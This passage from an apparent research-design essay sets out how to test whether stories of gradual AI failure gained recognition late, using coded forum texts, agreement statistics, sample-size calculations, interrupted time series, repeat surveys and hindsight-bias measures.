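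Ideally the coders wouldn't know what the study was for. *Casual Sexual Scripts on the Screen*, a content analysis of 200 episodes, used undergraduate coders who did not know its original purpose. They first practised on several episodes, which exposed problems with the coding scheme. Pairs of coders later checked 43 randomly chosen episodes. Language models could code far more texts than students, but many of the forum posts are probably in their training data, so removing the dates may not blind them to when the posts were written.

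The coders would classify each text's scenario as gradual failure, takeover, a mixture or something else. Stories like Part II of *What failure looks like* belong in the mixed category, but the study should also report its results with them counted as gradual. The coders would also record the writer's stance, which could range from a passing mention to a recommendation, with a separate category for rejecting the scenario. For gradual stories, they should also record whether the AI systems are misaligned, to separate Christiano's version of the idea from the 2025 paper's.

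The study needs a measure of coder agreement that accounts for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if coders agree perfectly and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses* treats 0.8 as good and 0.667 as acceptable. For 83% of theses, its coders agreed on whether the student had reported an effect size, but alpha was only 0.66.

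The gap between raw agreement and alpha is even larger for rare categories. Two coders who each label 10% of texts as gradual, and who agree on 90% of all texts, have an alpha of only about 0.44. Researchers studying gradual failure should therefore require an alpha of at least 0.8 for the scenario, and rewrite the coding instructions if alpha is lower in the pilot.

### How many texts

The number of texts depends on the change that researchers want to detect. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two shares:

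n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of texts from each period, and p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means a 5% risk of reporting a change if there was none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a change of the chosen size. For a rise from 10% to 20%, this gives:

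n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 197

So the study needs about 200 texts per period. A slightly different method in Gan's *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (2025) gives 195.

A study with 200 texts per period could look for a doubling of the share from 10%, but not a halving. A worked example about ankle surgery in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* needs 433 patients per group to compare rates of 5% and 10%. Showing that the share stayed between 5% and 20% of texts takes a similar number, about 450, mostly because the lower limit is only five points from 10%. The study could therefore detect late recognition, but it would often fail to distinguish steady recognition from a fade and revival.

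Several complications raise the number further:

- **Repeated authors**: people tend to return to the same subject, so three texts by one author are less informative than three by different authors. Naqvi and colleagues multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of texts per author and ICC is the correlation between them. With three texts per author and a correlation of 0.3, 200 texts become 320.
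- **Coding errors**: suppose coders miss 20% of gradual texts and wrongly label 5% of the others as gradual. A true rise from 10% to 20% would then look like a rise from 12.5% to 20%, and detecting it would take about 376 texts per period.
- **Rare claims**: if only 2% of early texts argue that people could lose control of aligned AI, detecting a doubling to 4% would take about 1,140 texts per period.

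The forums may not contain many suitable texts from 2019 to 2021. If so, researchers could code all of them, which would eliminate sampling error. But if the number of relevant texts were tiny, a few prolific authors could determine the result.

### Before and after January 2025

Comparing averages before and after the 2025 paper could mislead, because interest in gradual failure may already have been rising. An interrupted time series deals with this by estimating the earlier trend and asking whether the numbers left it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method with Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. The basic model, which Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected in 2020, is:

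Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Yₜ could be the share of links to threat-model posts in month *t* that go to early stories of gradual AI failure. T is the time since the series began, and T₀ is the time of the paper's release. Xₜ is 0 before the release and 1 after. β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is any immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues stress that researchers should decide beforehand what kind of effect they expect. A jump in February 2025 and a slow climb over the next year would both fit late recognition, but someone who tries every possibility and keeps the best fit is likely to find a pattern in noise. A change in slope after a three-month delay seems a reasonable choice, since people need time to read a long paper and write about it.

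The Italian example had 59 months of data, with 600 to 1,100 hospital admissions a month. Christiano's post received three to four links a month, far too few for reliable estimates. Researchers would have to combine links to all the early posts about gradual failure, and even then this analysis should be secondary to the analysis of the coded texts.

A single time series also can't separate the paper's effect from that of everything else that happened in 2025. *A comparison of four quasi-experimental methods* warns that time series without a comparison group can overestimate effects. The matched takeover posts could serve as that group, just as *Impact of legislative reform on coercive measure use* compares child psychiatry in Stockholm with services for young adults in the same region. However, if the new paper drew readers away from takeover stories, the gap would narrow partly because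 takeover posts lost readers, which would exaggerate the effect. Posts on the deliberate misuse of AI would make a useful second comparison group.

### Repeating the survey and testing memories

The 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues found similar probabilities for Part I and a classic takeover. Repeating its questions would show whether this has changed. Its authors acknowledge flaws in the original wording, including overlap between some scenarios, but using only a corrected version would make it impossible to tell whether different answers came from a change in opinion or from the new wording. Half the respondents could receive the old questions and the other half a revised set that adds a scenario in which AI systems stay aligned and people still lose influence.

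Even a successful repeat would only detect a fairly large shift. If answers vary about as much as they did for "Superintelligence" in 2020, comparing two separate groups of 75 people would reliably detect a change of seven or eight percentage points in the average. The 2020 averages were between 15% and 18%, so Part I would have to rise to roughly 25%. Asking the same people again would detect a smaller change, of about five points, if 42 of the original 75 replied and their old and new answers had a correlation of 0.7.

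This requires someone to link each person's answers, which could make people less honest. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* remembered feeling uneasy about an August 2020 survey, probably this one, because they were giving 65% to things they expected respected colleagues to give 10%. They gave their true estimates anyway, partly because they thought the survey was anonymous. An independent organisation should hold the names so that people feel safe answering honestly.

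The same people could help measure hindsight bias. Before showing them their old answers or mentioning the 2025 paper, researchers would ask them to recall what they had thought in 2020. People who discussed Part I on the forums between 2019 and 2021 could do this too, and blind coders would rate their old comments and recollections on the same scale.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?*, did something similar with Taiwan's 2014 mayoral elections. Participants predicted the vote in six cities and, five to ten weeks after the results, tried to recall their predictions. Each person's score was the distance between the prediction and the result, minus the distance between the recollection and the result. A positive score means the person remembered their prediction as closer to the result than it was.

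No catastrophe has happened, so the study would have to use each person's present opinion in place of a known result. Suppose someone gave Part I 5% in 2020, gives it 20% now and remembers having said 12%. The score is |5 − 20| − |12 − 20| = 7, so their memory has moved seven points towards their present view. The average score matters more than the number of people with a positive one. In Taiwan, 21 of the 24 participants shifted towards the result in at least one city, but each had six cities, so ordinary forgetting could produce many such cases.

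Researchers should ask separately whether the danger was foreseeable. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people's memories shifted towards the outcome while their ratings of its foreseeability fell. Krueger's complaint about "predictable" mistakes concerns foreseeability, which a memory test alone wouldn't measure.

### The ceiling on a repeat vote

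Asking LessWrong's members to vote again on the posts of 2019 couldn't show that Christiano's post gained recognition late. It ranked first in the original vote, so a repeat could only suggest that esteem for it has held steady or declined.

Even a fall would be hard to interpret, because the top post in any vote probably had some luck and would tend to do a little worse a second time even if nobody's opinion had changed. Researchers could compare its fall with that of "Risks from Learned Optimization", which came second. If both fell by similar amounts, luck or a different electorate would be a better explanation than a loss of interest in gradual failure.

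The two gradual stories that came 18th and 20th in the review of 2021 posts are more useful because they could rise or fall in a repeat vote. That vote should include all the original candidates, since a rise among a handful of chosen posts would be weak evidence of delayed recognition.

### Which results would decide the matter

Each kind of recognition should get its own verdict. The table lists the results that would support each history. For links, "parity" means early gradual posts receive between half and twice as many links as matched takeover posts.

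| | Share of texts on gradual failure | Links to early gradual posts | Repeat survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late recognition** | Lower than takeover's share and steady until January 2025, then a rise | Below parity until January 2025, then parity | Part I gains on takeover |
| **Steady recognition** | Steady across all three periods | Parity throughout | Little change since 2020 |
| **Early recognition that faded and revived** | A fall after 2021, then a rise | Parity, then below parity, then parity again | Cannot show a dip between 2020 and now |
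| **Undecided** | A confidence interval too wide to support any of these | Too few links, or a result that depends on which posts are matched | A change too small to detect |

The texts and the links both measure attention, so if they suggest different histories, the study should leave the question of attention undecided. The survey measures acceptance, so its results could differ from the links without contradicting them. A repeat survey can't reverse the 2020 result. If it showed Part I gaining relative to takeover, acceptance of Part I would have grown, but the two would still have started out roughly equal.

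No study design could recover all the evidence. Archived pages don't record how many people viewed them, and public grant lists leave out applications that funders rejected. Private discussion is a bigger loss, because Kulveit's complaint is mostly about conversations. A coder would find no trace of someone who drafted a gradual failure story in 2020, showed it to two unimpressed friends and gave up, or of a research team that discussed Part I every month without writing about it.
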